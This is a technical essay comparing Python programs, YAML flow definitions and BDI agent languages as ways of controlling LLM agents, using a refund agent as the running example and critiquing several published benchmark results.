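Suppose function A calls B, and B makes two model calls, C and then D. While C runs, the model's context includes the contexts of A, B and C. When C finishes, the runtime removes C's intermediate work and leaves a one-line summary in B. D then runs with the full contexts of A and B, plus that summary. Qi and colleagues conclude that the context grows with call depth, not the number of steps.

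That holds only if each function makes few calls. A function keeps a summary of every call that has returned to it, so the length of the context is roughly:

`L = Σ (own text of f + summary length × finished calls of f)`

where the sum runs over the functions f that are still open. A loop that handles 1,000 messages in one function adds 1,000 summaries at a depth of two. That is far less than 1,000 full transcripts, but it does grow with the number of steps, and the developer has to nest the work or drop old summaries to stop it.

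Summaries also lose information. If the customer sent a photograph of the broken kettle and the summary of the policy decision doesn't mention it, the model may draft a reply asking for one. The runtime keeps the full record for debugging, but the model call that drafts the reply doesn't receive it.

### What the OSWorld result measures

As evidence, Qi and colleagues report a score on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps. They list the same model without their program at 72.1%, with up to 100 steps.

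The two percentages cover different tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the 86.8% covers only three domains: the Chrome browser (93.5%), tasks that span several applications (80.0%) and the operating system (100%). The 72.1% matches the model's score for the whole benchmark in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The appendix also gives the model's scores in those three domains, and weighting them by the number of tasks yields about 70%. The mismatch therefore doesn't favour the new agent, but the omission of ten tasks does. *OpenProgram*, the package that implements the approach, lists 72.6 out of 91 for tasks across several applications, a domain with 101 tasks. The other ten needed login details that the testers didn't have. Counting all ten as failures would lower the total to about 82%, which is about 12 points above the model alone.

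The paper and its appendix don't define a step, but the documentation of what appears to be the same agent, Fu's *GUI Agent Harness* (2026), does. In one step, the program takes a screenshot and detects the buttons and text on it, a model call checks whether the last action worked, a second model call plans the next action, and the program carries it out. Fifteen steps can therefore involve 30 model calls. One available action, `general`, hands control to the model with full access to the command line and files, so a single such step can contain a whole piece of work. According to the leaderboard, the run that scored 72.1% had no such way to run code. Comparing 15 steps with 100 therefore doesn't measure the difference in effort.

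The agent's design is a bigger problem for the argument. The program fixes the cycle of looking, checking, planning and acting, and it caps the number of steps, but the model still picks every action and decides when the task is done. Qi and colleagues say the model shouldn't make these control decisions. The improvement could come from the checking step, the button detector, the stored images of interface elements or the command line. The developer of *GUI Agent Harness* also announced a Chrome score of 93.5% in March 2026, two weeks before rebuilding its core on Agentic Programming. If that is the score in the paper, more than a quarter of the tasks didn't test the approach.

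Other results on Yutori's list suggest how much a good surrounding program can improve scores. Another company's agent reached 81.5% on the full benchmark with Sonnet 4.6. But by August 2026, Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 86.0% without such a program.

### Whether errors compound

The formula p^N rests on assumptions that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state openly. The accuracy of a step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the run. They also point out that the formula favours better models as much as it condemns long tasks. Solving it for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s gives:

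`H = ln(s) / ln(p)`

For s = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends H from 69 steps to 693.

Agents correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents on desktop and web tasks. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. They repaired 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, where the researchers tested a different model. Weak models recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

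Long runs can also go better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks with web services. The models passed chains of 20 at a rate 33 percentage points higher than the product of their rates on the single tasks. Repair may explain part of this gap. The grading also explains some of it, because a chain passes if the final answer and the earlier results it depends on are right. An agent can therefore skip tasks that nothing later needs, and successful runs on the longest chains typically took 14 calls rather than 20.

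Other evidence, however, suggests that errors are more likely after earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as words came in. They then varied the number of mistakes in the history. The more mistakes a model saw in its earlier answers, the more it made later. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and concludes that errors are positively correlated.

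That inference needs an extra step, because reliability falls faster than p^N only if the error rate rises during the run, as it did in the running-total experiment. Correlation alone makes flawless runs more common, since the errors cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case, a model that gets all 50 steps right in 99% of runs and all of them wrong in the rest has a step accuracy of 0.99 and a success rate of 99%, rather than the 61% expected with independent errors. Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that the failure rate falls during a task and withdraws an earlier hypothesis that it is constant. Both patterns can occur together, because an error can make the next one more likely within a run, while across many runs the hard cases fail early and leave the easier ones.

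The compounding premise is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail, and it matters little for the refund agent, which has only a handful of steps. The better reason for enforcement is that some errors, such as paying without approval, can't be repaired even if the model notices them. If the model skips approval in one large refund out of a thousand, a shop with 10,000 large refunds a year makes about ten unapproved payments, however short each run is. An `if` statement that checks for approval before the payment prevents all of them.

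This reason doesn't depend on sampling either. A developer can remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next token, but still has no guarantee that the choice is right.

Moving control into the program has a drawback that Qi and colleagues hardly discuss. The Python agent makes at least five model calls when it pays a large refund. If each call independently has a 99% chance of being right, about 5% of these runs contain a wrong judgement, and the program acts on it. If the first call misclassifies a refund request as a general question, `handle` sends the customer to ordinary support and ends. A model in charge of the whole conversation might have corrected the error two messages later, but the Python agent can do so only if the developer has written code for returning to the refund process.

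The argument does not single out Python either. Any engine that runs a loop exactly eight times meets the requirement, whether the loop is written in Python or YAML. Qi and colleagues accept this for LangGraph, where they say control is already in code. They object more narrowly that a LangGraph developer declares the nodes and edges before the run, whereas a program can determine its calls as it runs. They also object that all LangGraph nodes share one state, whereas a function discards its intermediate work when it returns. Determining calls during the run is of little benefit to a developer who knows the steps in advance, as in the refund agent.

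### Prompts and logic in one file

The main objection to this form is that it tangles prompts with logic. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), who present a YAML language for flow definitions, argue in *AgentSPEX* that developers of such Python systems may have to change prompts and code together when a new model behaves slightly differently.

They tested this by upgrading the model in three agents from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and running the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems to fix.

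| Agent | Change in points | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSPEX | −0.2 | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | −1.2 | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Live-SWE-agent | −6.8 | 78.0% | 71.2% |

The AgentSPEX agent changed least, but the result is weak evidence about notation. The three agents differ in their prompts, their tools and the way they work, and nobody ran one agent in two notations. Chance also plays a part. For a score near 77% on 500 tasks, the standard error is:

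`√(0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.019`

or 1.9 points, and for the difference between two independent scores it is about 2.7. Using the same 500 tasks for both models may reduce that somewhat, but changes of 0.2 and 1.2 points are indistinguishable. Live-SWE-agent's drop is probably real. It can't be due to Python alone if mini-SWE-agent, the other comparison system, held up. The 78.0% is also an average of a published score and a local rerun.

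The test also measures the wrong thing. If the objection is right, developers will need more work to adapt a tangled system. Wang and colleagues measured how far the scores fell when the model changed, but did not count the edits needed to restore them.

Records of real projects suggest that model upgrades are a minor reason for changing prompts. Tafreshipour and colleagues collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 projects, up to August 2024. They classed 59.7% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a prompt as work on new features. Of 62 commit messages that described a prompt change in detail, only three concerned a new model or other technology. Both figures are rough, because a language model sorted the commits using a method with a reported accuracy of about 51%, and most developers didn't mention the prompt change in their commit messages. But if prompts mostly change because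 the agent is getting a new feature, the code has to change too, and it helps to see the prompt and code together.

Embedded prompts are tangled with Python code in two ways: they sit in the same file, and they have to agree with the program's logic. A developer who wants a colleague without programming skills to edit the wording can move the prompts into a separate file and load them from there, but they still have to agree with the logic. If the shop starts to offer partial refunds, for example, the prompt has to explain them, `covered` needs a fourth value, and the program needs a branch for it. These three edits belong together in any notation. An AgentSPEX file has the same dependence, and it also places the instructions for each step beside the control flow.

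Python makes it easy to update one place and forget another. Tafreshipour and colleagues describe a prompt in which a developer changed "400 lines" to "150 lines" near the top but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end. In the refund agent, the $100 limit is in an `elif`. If the policy text also includes the limit and the shop raises it to $150 only there, the program will still require approval for a $101 refund, while the model gives customers $150 as the limit for refunds without approval.

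## Explicit flow definitions

When an engine runs the refund agent from a flow definition, the only ordinary code left is in the functions that the steps call, such as `find_order` and `pay_refund`.

### The parts of a flow

A flow has five parts:

`F = (K, N, E, s, ⊕)`

K is the set of keys in the state, such as `order` and `approved`. N is the set of nodes. Each node reads the state and returns an update, which holds new values for some of the keys. E is the set of edges. An edge (m, c, n) leads from node m to node n under c, a true-or-false condition on the state. The run begins at the start node s. ⊕ gives each key a rule for merging its old value with the updates.

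The engine works in rounds. Every active node reads the same state σ, and the engine merges their updates into a new state σ′. If nodes a and b both write to a key k, its new value is:

`σ′(k) = σ(k) ⊕ₖ u_a(k) ⊕ₖ u_b(k)`

The engine then tests the edges that leave the active nodes. The nodes for the next round are:

`{ n : (m, c, n) ∈ E, m was active, c is true in σ′ }`

When this set is empty, the run ends. LangGraph follows this scheme closely. LangChain's *Graph API* calls a round a super-step and a merge rule a reducer.

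The usual merge rule replaces the old value with the new one, which works as long as only one node writes to a key in each round. Suppose one node of the refund agent reads the courier's record while another examines the customer's photograph, and both write to `evidence`. With replacement, one finding would overwrite the other. LangGraph instead stops with an error, as LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* explains. The developer can avoid the error by defining a merge rule that combines the values, for example by appending both to a list.

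The engine can also follow several edges from one node at once, which is useful for parallel work but dangerous before a payment. If a developer adds a conditional edge from the policy decision to staff approval and forgets to delete an older, unconditional edge to payment, the engine asks staff for approval and pays in the same round. LangChain warns developers not to mix fixed and conditional routing from one node, because both paths can run. A missing edge can end the run too early. For example, if the decision has edges for "yes" and "no" but none for "unclear", the customer gets no reply in an unclear case.

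### The refund agent as a flow

No product reads exactly the notation below, but most of the real designs have equivalents for its parts.

```yaml
start: classify
state: {drafts: 0, approved: not needed, withdrawn: false, payment: none}
nodes:
  classify:
    judge: "Does this message ask for a refund? {{message}}"
    save_as: is_refund
    next: [{if: is_refund, to: find}, {to: support}]
  find:
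    run: find_order
    save_as: order
    next: [{to: decide}]
  decide:
    judge: "Does the policy cover this? {{policy}} {{order}} {{message}}"
    fields: {covered: ["yes", "no", "unclear"], reason: text}
    save_as: decision
    next:
      - {if: decision.covered != "yes", to: draft}
      - {if: order.amount > 100, to: approve}
      - {to: inbox}
  approve:
    run: ask_approval
    save_as: approved
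    next: [{if: approved, to: inbox}, {to: draft}]
  inbox:
    run: read_new_messages
    save_as: new_messages
    next: [{to: withdrawal}]
  withdrawal:
    judge: "Do these messages withdraw the request? {{new_messages}}"
    save_as: withdrawn
    next: [{if: withdrawn, to: draft}, {to: pay}]
  pay:
    run: pay_refund
    save_as: payment
    next: [{to: draft}]
  draft:
    write: "Write to the customer. {{message}} {{order}} {{decision}}
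      Approved: {{approved}}. Withdrawn: {{withdrawn}}. Paid: {{payment}}."
    save_as: reply
    add: {drafts: 1}
    next: [{to: check}]
  check:
    judge: "Does the reply fit the facts and the policy? {{reply}}
      {{policy}} {{order}} {{decision}} {{approved}} {{withdrawn}} {{payment}}"
    save_as: fits
    next:
      - {if: fits, to: send}
      - {if: drafts < 4, to: draft}
      - {to: person}
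  send: {run: send_reply}
  person: {run: hand_to_person}
  support: {run: ordinary_support}
```

A `judge` node sends the model a question with a fixed set of answers, a `write` node requests text from it, and a `run` node calls a function with the state. The engine follows the first edge whose condition holds, so each later edge implicitly requires the earlier conditions to be false. The merge rule is replacement for every key except `drafts`, which uses addition.

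Suppose a customer writes that a $140 kettle arrived broken. The engine first validates the file. For example, it checks that every `to` names an existing node, so a misspelt `aprove` stops the run before any model call. It then starts at `classify` and replaces `{{message}}` in the template with the customer's text. The node's type determines what the engine does next, which here is to send the prompt to the model. It saves the answer as `is_refund`, tests the edges and picks `find`. Finally, it writes a checkpoint, which stores the state and the name of the next node.

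The engine repeats this cycle at each node. `find` stores the order and `decide` stores a "yes" with a reason. The second edge from `decide` matches because 140 is more than 100, so the engine moves to `approve`. Staff may not answer until morning, so the process that ran the flow can stop in the meantime. The checkpoint holds everything the engine needs to continue. Once staff approve, the engine loads the checkpoint, finds no new messages in the inbox and pays. If the model then rejects the first draft, `drafts` is 1 and the engine goes back to `draft`. If the fourth draft fails too, `drafts < 4` is false and a person takes over.

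A checkpoint between nodes doesn't record how far a node got. If the server crashes after the bank has accepted the payment but before the engine writes its next checkpoint, the engine will run `pay` again. LangGraph nodes restart from the beginning in this way, and LangChain recommends idempotency keys, which are identifiers that the program sends with a payment so that the payment service can recognise a repeat.

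### What each model call receives

A flow can fix the order of the model calls without making clear what text each call contains. AgentSPEX, the YAML language that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, has two keywords that control this text. A `task` starts a new conversation, so the model receives the instruction and any values its template inserts. A `step` continues a conversation, so the model also receives the earlier instructions, replies and tool results. Each runs a full agent loop, with a limit on tool calls or tokens. The engine therefore enforces the order of tasks and steps, but not the order of tool calls within them.

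The `draft` node above has the same flaw as the Python version, because the model never receives the draft that failed. In AgentSPEX, a developer could pass it on with two tasks:

```yaml
- task:
    instruction: "List any errors in this reply: {{reply}} {{facts}}"
    save_as: errors
- task:
    instruction: "Correct this reply: {{reply}} Errors: {{errors}}"
    save_as: reply
```

The templates show which parts of the state reach each call. With `step`, the second instruction could just be "Correct the reply", but a reader would have to reread the file to find out what else the context contained.

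IBM's PDL accumulates context by default. Each block of text in the file joins a background context, and a model block sends everything gathered so far:

```yaml
text:
- "Does the policy cover this refund? ${ policy } ${ message }\n"
- def: decision
  model: ollama_chat/granite3.3:8b
  parser: json
  spec: { covered: str, reason: str }
```

The model block takes its prompt from the plain-text line above it, and the interpreter checks the reply against the types in `spec`. This is what Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Prompting Patterns with PDL*, mean by bringing prompts to the forefront.

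Microsoft's format does the reverse. The example in Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026) is a support desk where `TriageAgent` classifies each request and the flow passes it to a billing, sales or general support agent. The file refers to the agents by name, but the agents are in a project on Microsoft's hosting platform. A reviewer reading the file can confirm that billing requests go to the billing agent, but not what `TriageAgent` counts as billing. If someone renames the category from "Billing" to "Payments" in the agent but not in the file, the file's condition stops matching and those customers go to general support without an error.

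Vaziri and colleagues also offer evidence that control over prompts helps. IBM had built an agent for IT compliance work on CrewAI, a Python framework with a ready-made agent loop. In each cycle, the model had to produce a thought in English and a tool request in JSON, and small models often got the JSON wrong. The PDL version split this into two model calls and added a parser that repaired typical mistakes, such as a field called `name` instead of `tool_name`. With a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 8B, the success rate rose fourfold. With GPT-4o, the share of tests in which the agent called no tool fell from 22.4% to 2.4%, over roughly 200 tests per version.

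These effects are large, but they come from the extra call and the parser, both of which a developer could write in Python. The comparison is between a loop the developers could change and one they couldn't.

### Conditions and loops

AgentSPEX has `if` and `switch` for branches, `while` with an iteration limit, `for_each` for lists, and `parallel` and `gather` for concurrent work. With `call`, one workflow runs another and receives its result. A developer can also register a workflow as a tool, which lets an otherwise free agent run an enforced procedure. For example, the model can choose whether to start a refund workflow, but the engine controls its steps.

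Microsoft's conditions use Power Fx, a formula language similar to Excel's. An initial equals sign marks an expression, so the triage condition is `=Local.Triage.Category = "Billing"`, where the second equals sign compares two values. The actions include `If`, `Foreach`, `RepeatUntil` and `GotoAction`, which jumps to any action by its identifier. Microsoft's *Declarative Workflows - Overview* has an example of a retry loop that adds one to a counter and uses `GotoAction` to jump back while there have been fewer than three attempts.

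PayPal's language leaves out more. Daunis (2025), in *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows*, defines a pipeline P as either empty or a statement S followed by another pipeline:

`P ::= ε | S; P`

Developers write pipelines as chains of method calls, which a compiler turns into JSON for the engine. A statement can set a value, call a function, ask a model to choose among tools, branch with `when` or repeat with `forEach`. Daunis defines the branch by what the engine does with it. With σ for the stored variables, and leaving out the accumulated responses and the available tools, the rule is:

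`⟨when(C, P₁, P₂); P, σ⟩ → ⟨P₁; P, σ⟩   if C is true in σ`

`⟨when(C, P₁, P₂); P, σ⟩ → ⟨P₂; P, σ⟩   otherwise`

The engine replaces the branch with the pipeline it selects and then continues with the rest. There is no `while`, so the redrafting loop would have to be a `forEach` over a list of four items that returns early once a draft passes. A loop over a finite list always ends, provided that each call inside it ends. Daunis claims that these rules make execution deterministic, but the paper gives rules only for `when` and for setting a value, not for model calls, which can return different text each time.

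In SPL, Gong uses separate keywords for work by a model and work by a program. `GENERATE` and `EVALUATE` call a model, while `SOLVE` and `ASSERT` run Python expressions. Two of the refund agent's rules might look like this:

```
ASSERT {@amount} <= 100 or {@approved}
OTHERWISE RETURN @reply WITH status = 'needs_approval'

WHILE 'the reply does not fit the facts' DO
    GENERATE redraft(@reply, @facts) INTO @reply
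END
```

A program checks the approval, and a model judges the loop's quoted condition before each round. The loop is limited to five rounds by default, which the developer would have to lower to three. A reader can tell which checks are rules and which are judgements without knowing what any function does.

In `EVALUATE` branches, though, the notation makes it easy to confuse enforced checks with model judgements. The interpreter handles an equality test itself but sends a quoted condition to a model. By that rule, `WHEN = 'approved'` compares two strings, but leaving out the equals sign, as in `WHEN 'approved'`, would replace the enforced check with a model's judgement.

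Gong tested the combination on 20 maths problems with ten models, three times each. The model broke each problem into expressions, which a maths program evaluated. Depending on the model, 32% to 93% of runs got through every expression without an error. This measures whether a model can write usable expressions, but not the gain over a model working alone, because the comparison runs counted any non-empty answer as a pass.

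### PayPal's line counts

Daunis's abstract says complex shopping workflows take under 50 lines in PayPal's language, compared with more than 500 lines of imperative code. The paper's evaluation reports 220 lines against 850 for identical functionality, a ratio of about four to one rather than ten to one. The paper prints neither program. The count also depends on which code is included. For example, a product search takes one line in a pipeline because the search function is written elsewhere.

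For the refund agent, by contrast, the flow is longer. It has 52 lines, while the Python version has 29 without imports and blank lines. YAML uses a line for nearly every property of a node, whereas in Python the order of the lines also sets the order of the steps. However, the Python program does less, since it loses a waiting request if the server restarts.

The evaluation also found that, over 1,000 customer sessions, the success rate rose from 78% to 89% and the average number of steps fell from 9.2 to 6.4. Notation alone wouldn't make the same procedure succeed more often, so the two systems must have behaved differently. Daunis attributes the shorter sessions mainly to parallel execution and better branching. Development time fell from 48 hours to 16, but Daunis doesn't report which version the team wrote first, and a second version usually takes less time.

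### What comes from the notation and what from the engine

Advocates of flow definitions claim four main gains, and the engine accounts for much of them.

| Claimed gain | Contribution of the notation | Contribution of the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewable changes | Keeps changes to the steps apart from other code | Can load a new version without a new release |
| Portability | One file for several programming languages | Has to exist in each language |
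| Editing by non-programmers | No Python needed for wording and order | May include a visual editor |
| Resumable runs | Gives each stopping place a name | Saves and restores the state |

Developers can review changes to Python just as they review changes to YAML. With a restricted format, though, a reviewer also knows that a change to the flow can't have altered what `pay_refund` does. PDL loses this advantage wherever a file contains blocks of Python. PayPal's engine can also load pipelines from a database while the service runs, which according to Daunis allowed the team to revert a misbehaving agent instantly. But unless the team adds tests for pipelines, a bad change loaded this way can reach customers without the tests that a code release must pass.

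Flow definitions also have limited portability between languages. Daunis describes one pipeline running on Java, Python and Go systems, but each system needs its own version of every custom function the pipeline calls. Microsoft's overview, which covers the prerelease packages, gives different file layouts for C# and Python, and some actions work only in C#. In the 1.0 announcement's example, Python code loads a file with the C# layout, so the difference between the two has narrowed. SPL instead compiles one file into LangGraph, Go or TypeScript code.

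Non-programmers can change an instruction or move a step in a flow definition. They still need a programmer to add a new tool, and may need one to write a condition like `=And(Local.attempts < 3, Not(Local.success))`.

The ability to resume a run depends almost entirely on the engine, not on whether the workflow is written in code or as a flow definition. Microsoft loads a YAML workflow into the same type of object as a workflow written in code, and both run on the same system. LangGraph saves checkpoints for its graphs and also for its Functional API, in which developers mark ordinary functions as tasks. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* adds recovery from failures to both. AWS sells one product of each kind, and its *Durable functions or Step Functions* lists automatic state management and failure recovery for both.

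The notation affects what happens to waiting runs when the developer changes the agent. An engine resumes a graph from the saved state and the name of the next node. To resume ordinary code, it typically runs the function again from the top and substitutes saved results for the calls that have already finished, a method that AWS's *Durable functions* calls checkpoint and replay. Suppose 200 refunds are waiting for approval when the shop adds a fraud check before the approval step. In the code version, the saved results may no longer match the calls, which LangChain warns about for tasks. In the graph version, the waiting runs continue from `approve`, as long as nobody has renamed or removed that node, but all 200 skip the fraud check because they have already passed the point where it was added.

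An engine can also draw a graph before running it. According to LangChain, its Functional API doesn't support this because the graph takes shape only during the run. But even in LangGraph, the developer has to list a node's possible destinations if the node's own function picks the next node, so that LangGraph can draw those edges.

AgentSPEX gives every operation a hierarchical number, so 3.2.1 is the first substep in the second iteration of operation 3. After each step, its engine saves the numbers of the completed steps, the values of all variables, earlier outputs and the state of the agent's sandbox. It also records a trace of model replies and tool results, which makes selective replay possible. A developer who has reworded the reply prompt can load the recorded results of all earlier steps and run only the rest live. Since the earlier results stay the same, any difference in the reply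 comes from the new wording or from chance, and it takes several live runs to tell which. Selective replay is also a feature of the engine, and APPL's recorded model replies serve a similar purpose in Python.

### Structures nobody foresaw

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) argues that declarative workflow systems can't adapt the structure of a task during a run. How serious this limitation is depends on what the developer doesn't know in advance. If only the number of items is unknown, flow languages can handle it. AgentSPEX has `for_each`, and LangGraph has `Send`, which runs a node in parallel for each item, with a separate input each time. If the developer can't predict the order of tool calls within a step, the model can choose it inside a node.

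An unforeseen kind of request is harder to handle. If a customer asks to swap the kettle for one in a different colour, the refund flow passes the message to ordinary support because it has no branch for exchanges. The Python version does the same, since its developer didn't think of exchanges either. Both a flow and a program are limited to the cases that somebody wrote down, unless a model can add steps.

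In SemaClaw, a framework for personal assistants, a model first writes a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a deterministic scheduler then executes it. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to an earlier node, so a redrafting loop would have to fit inside a single node. Each run still has a visible structure, but approval is no longer guaranteed, because the scheduler enforces whatever order the model wrote and the model may have left out the approval step. Zhu and colleagues therefore enforce permissions separately, through a runtime that asks the user for authorisation before high-risk actions, whatever the graph contains.

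### A weaker programming language

Flow formats tend to begin as a list of steps, then gain conditions, loops, variables, functions and imports, until they do much of what Python does, but with fewer supporting tools. AgentSPEX, for example, has a keyword for adding to a number. PDL has function definitions, and the first example in the 2025 paper defines its search tool in Python inside the YAML. Microsoft's retry loop uses a jump instruction, which Python's designers left out of the language.

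A language with unlimited loops, tests and arithmetic can in principle compute anything that Python can, but it is less convenient. For example, a 30-day limit that excludes public holidays takes a few lines of Python with a date library but could take a page of formulas. Microsoft itself recommends code for complex custom logic, and most participants in Wang and colleagues' user study preferred LangGraph for complex, multi-step agents. As a format becomes more powerful, tools can also determine less about a file before it runs.

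The argument for a less expressive language is that it rules out some faults. Daunis deliberately excludes unbounded recursion and arbitrary code, and accepts that developers sometimes need workarounds. One workaround is a custom function with direct access to a model, which Daunis concedes "breaks the declarative paradigm". Developers can keep most of the benefit by limiting the flow to steps and simple comparisons such as `order.amount > 100`, and putting anything that needs a calculation into a function with its own tests. A team that is debugging formulas in YAML would do better to write that part in Python.

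### Withdrawal at any moment

The refund flow checks for a withdrawal once, just before `pay`. This catches a customer who writes "never mind" while staff are considering the request, but staff still spend time on it. To stop sooner, the flow needs an exit from each earlier node for each event that can end the process, so n nodes and m events require n × m extra edges. Four nodes come before the inbox check, so exits for withdrawals and cancelled orders would add eight edges to the current 16.

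Even then the customer couldn't withdraw in the middle of a step, such as while `approve` waits overnight, because the engine tests edges only after a node has finished. BPMN solves both problems by letting the developer put several steps in a box and attach one exit to its border, which takes effect as soon as the customer withdraws. In Python, a developer can also use a single piece of code, which runs `handle` as a task and cancels it when a message arrives. Cancelling is risky if the payment has already begun.

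None of this helps with a message that arrives while the model is still reading the earlier ones. A simpler rule handles that case by having `pay_refund` refuse to pay while the inbox contains an unread message from the customer. A program can check this at the moment of payment without any judgement and send the run back to `inbox`, where the model works out whether the message is a withdrawal. Because the check is in the payment function, it applies to every route to payment, in a flow or in a Python program.

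### The end of Agent Builder

Vendors have moved both toward and away from flow definitions. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Agent Builder, its visual canvas for flows, and the product shut down on November 30. Microsoft's declarative workflows for Python reached version 1.0 on July 23 of the same year, when the .NET package was already stable.

Customers praised the product at its launch. Ramp, a financial technology company, said the canvas cut its iteration cycles by 70% and helped product, legal and engineering staff work together.

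The withdrawal shows the risk of keeping a flow where only one vendor's engine can run it. According to OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder*, users who had exported their workflows as code could continue with that code, while others had to rebuild theirs from whatever notes, tests and configuration they had kept.

OpenAI's notices give no reason for the withdrawal and no figures on usage or failures, so they don't show whether graphs are hard to read or unreliable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the same closing date for the Evals testing platform and for reusable prompts, which developers were to move into their application code. OpenAI may have been cutting back the tools it hosted for developers. Microsoft's release is equally weak evidence for flow definitions. It suggests the company expects demand, but the announcement contains no measurements, and Microsoft still offers workflows written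 in code.

OpenAI admits in its migration guide that a workspace agent created by describing a workflow to ChatGPT may fail to reproduce that workflow if it depends on fixed steps. A shop that moved its refund flow this way would have to test whether approval still came before every large payment, whereas the exported code would keep the branch that requires approval.

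## Goals, beliefs and rules in AgentSpeak and GOAL

A Python program and a flow definition both contain the order of the refund agent's steps. In AgentSpeak and GOAL, two agent programming languages that predate LLMs, the developer writes rules instead of an overall order. Each rule has a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. An interpreter repeatedly looks for a rule whose condition holds and acts on it, which changes the beliefs or goals, so different rules apply next. A program in either language can call an LLM to carry out an action or to turn a customer's message into a belief.

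### Beliefs, desires and intentions

AgentSpeak is based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agency, which also influenced GOAL. The model comes from philosophical work on how people decide what to do. Beliefs are statements the agent stores about its surroundings, desires are states it should bring about, and intentions are courses of action it has committed to. In a program, all three are ordinary data. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three, while sociologists and distributed AI researchers thought it might need more.

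Working out a plan for each goal from scratch can take too much computation for an agent that has to respond quickly. In the Procedural Reasoning System, a design from 1987, developers instead wrote the plans in advance and the agent chose among them as it ran. Anand Rao condensed the main features of this design into AgentSpeak in 1996. The AgentSpeak examples below use the syntax of Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of the language.

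### Plans in AgentSpeak

An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans. Every plan has the same form:

```
triggering event : context condition <- body.
```

The triggering event is a change that makes the plan relevant. A plus sign stands for an added belief or goal, and a minus sign for a removed one. The context condition lists what the agent must believe to use the plan. The body is a sequence of actions, belief updates and further goals. An exclamation mark indicates an achievement goal, which triggers other plans. A question mark indicates a test goal, which looks something up in the agent's beliefs.

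Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe an agent that books concert tickets. Slightly shortened, its plans look like this:

```
+concert(A, V) : likes(A)
   <- !book_tickets(A, V).

+!book_tickets(A, V) : not busy(phone)
   <- ?phone_number(V, N); call(N); !choose_seats(A, V).
```

News that artist A will play at venue V triggers the concert plan. If the agent's stored beliefs include `likes(A)`, the agent adopts the goal of booking tickets. That goal triggers the booking plan if the phone isn't busy. The agent then looks up the venue's number N, makes the call and adopts the goal of choosing seats.

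The goal `!book_tickets` resembles a function call, except that a call runs one particular function, while a goal can have any number of plans. A developer could add a plan that books online when the phone is busy, without editing the two plans above. Within a plan's body, however, the steps run in a fixed order, as in Python. An AgentSpeak program is therefore a collection of short procedures, and events determine which one runs next.

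### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. It adds new information to the beliefs. Each change becomes an event, and so does each goal that a running plan adopts.
2. It takes one waiting event.
3. It finds the relevant plans, whose triggering events match the event.
4. It keeps the applicable plans, whose context conditions follow from the current beliefs.
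5. It chooses one applicable plan.
6. It adds that plan to the agent's intentions.
7. It picks one intention and runs one step of it.

With P for the plan library, B for the beliefs and e for the event, the relevant plans R and the applicable plans A are:

`R = { p ∈ P : the triggering event of p matches e }`

`A = { p ∈ R : B ⊨ the context condition of p }`

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows from the beliefs on its left.

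An intention is a stack of unfinished plans, much like the stack of open function calls in Python. When the booking plan reaches `!choose_seats`, the interpreter puts a plan for choosing seats on top of the stack and suspends the booking plan until that plan finishes. An outside event, such as news of another concert, starts a separate intention. An agent handling 50 refunds can therefore have 50 intentions and advance each one a step at a time.

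AgentSpeak doesn't specify how to choose among several events, plans or intentions, and leaves this to selection functions that the developer can supply. Jason normally picks the first applicable plan in the program text and runs one step of each intention in turn. The same plans can therefore behave differently with other selection functions.

The interpreter tests a plan's context condition only when it chooses that plan. If the phone line becomes busy after that, the agent still tries to call.

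### When a plan fails

*Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, lists three causes of failure in Jason. The agent may have no relevant or applicable plan for a goal, a test goal may find no matching belief, or an action may fail. If a plan for the goal `!g` fails, Jason creates the event `-!g`, and the developer can write a plan that responds to it. Rao included this event in his original syntax but did not define its meaning.

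A failure plan can clean up before another attempt. This matters because an agent's actions change the world, and the interpreter can't undo them by returning to an earlier point in the program. A failure plan can also simply try again, which is enough to write the refund agent's redrafting loop:

```
+!reply(O) : true
   <- draft_reply(O); check_reply(O); send_reply(O).

-!reply(O) : drafts(O, N) & N < 4
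   <- !reply(O).

-!reply(O) : true
   <- hand_to_person(O).
```

Here O is the order number, and `draft_reply` calls the model and updates the number of drafts, N. If the checking model rejects the draft, `check_reply` fails and the agent starts again. After the fourth rejected draft, the last plan passes the case to a person. The code has no loop statement, so readers can find the loop only by noticing that a failure plan adopts the goal that failed. The plans also treat all failures alike, so if the mail server is down, `send_reply` fails and the agent replaces a draft that had already passed the check.

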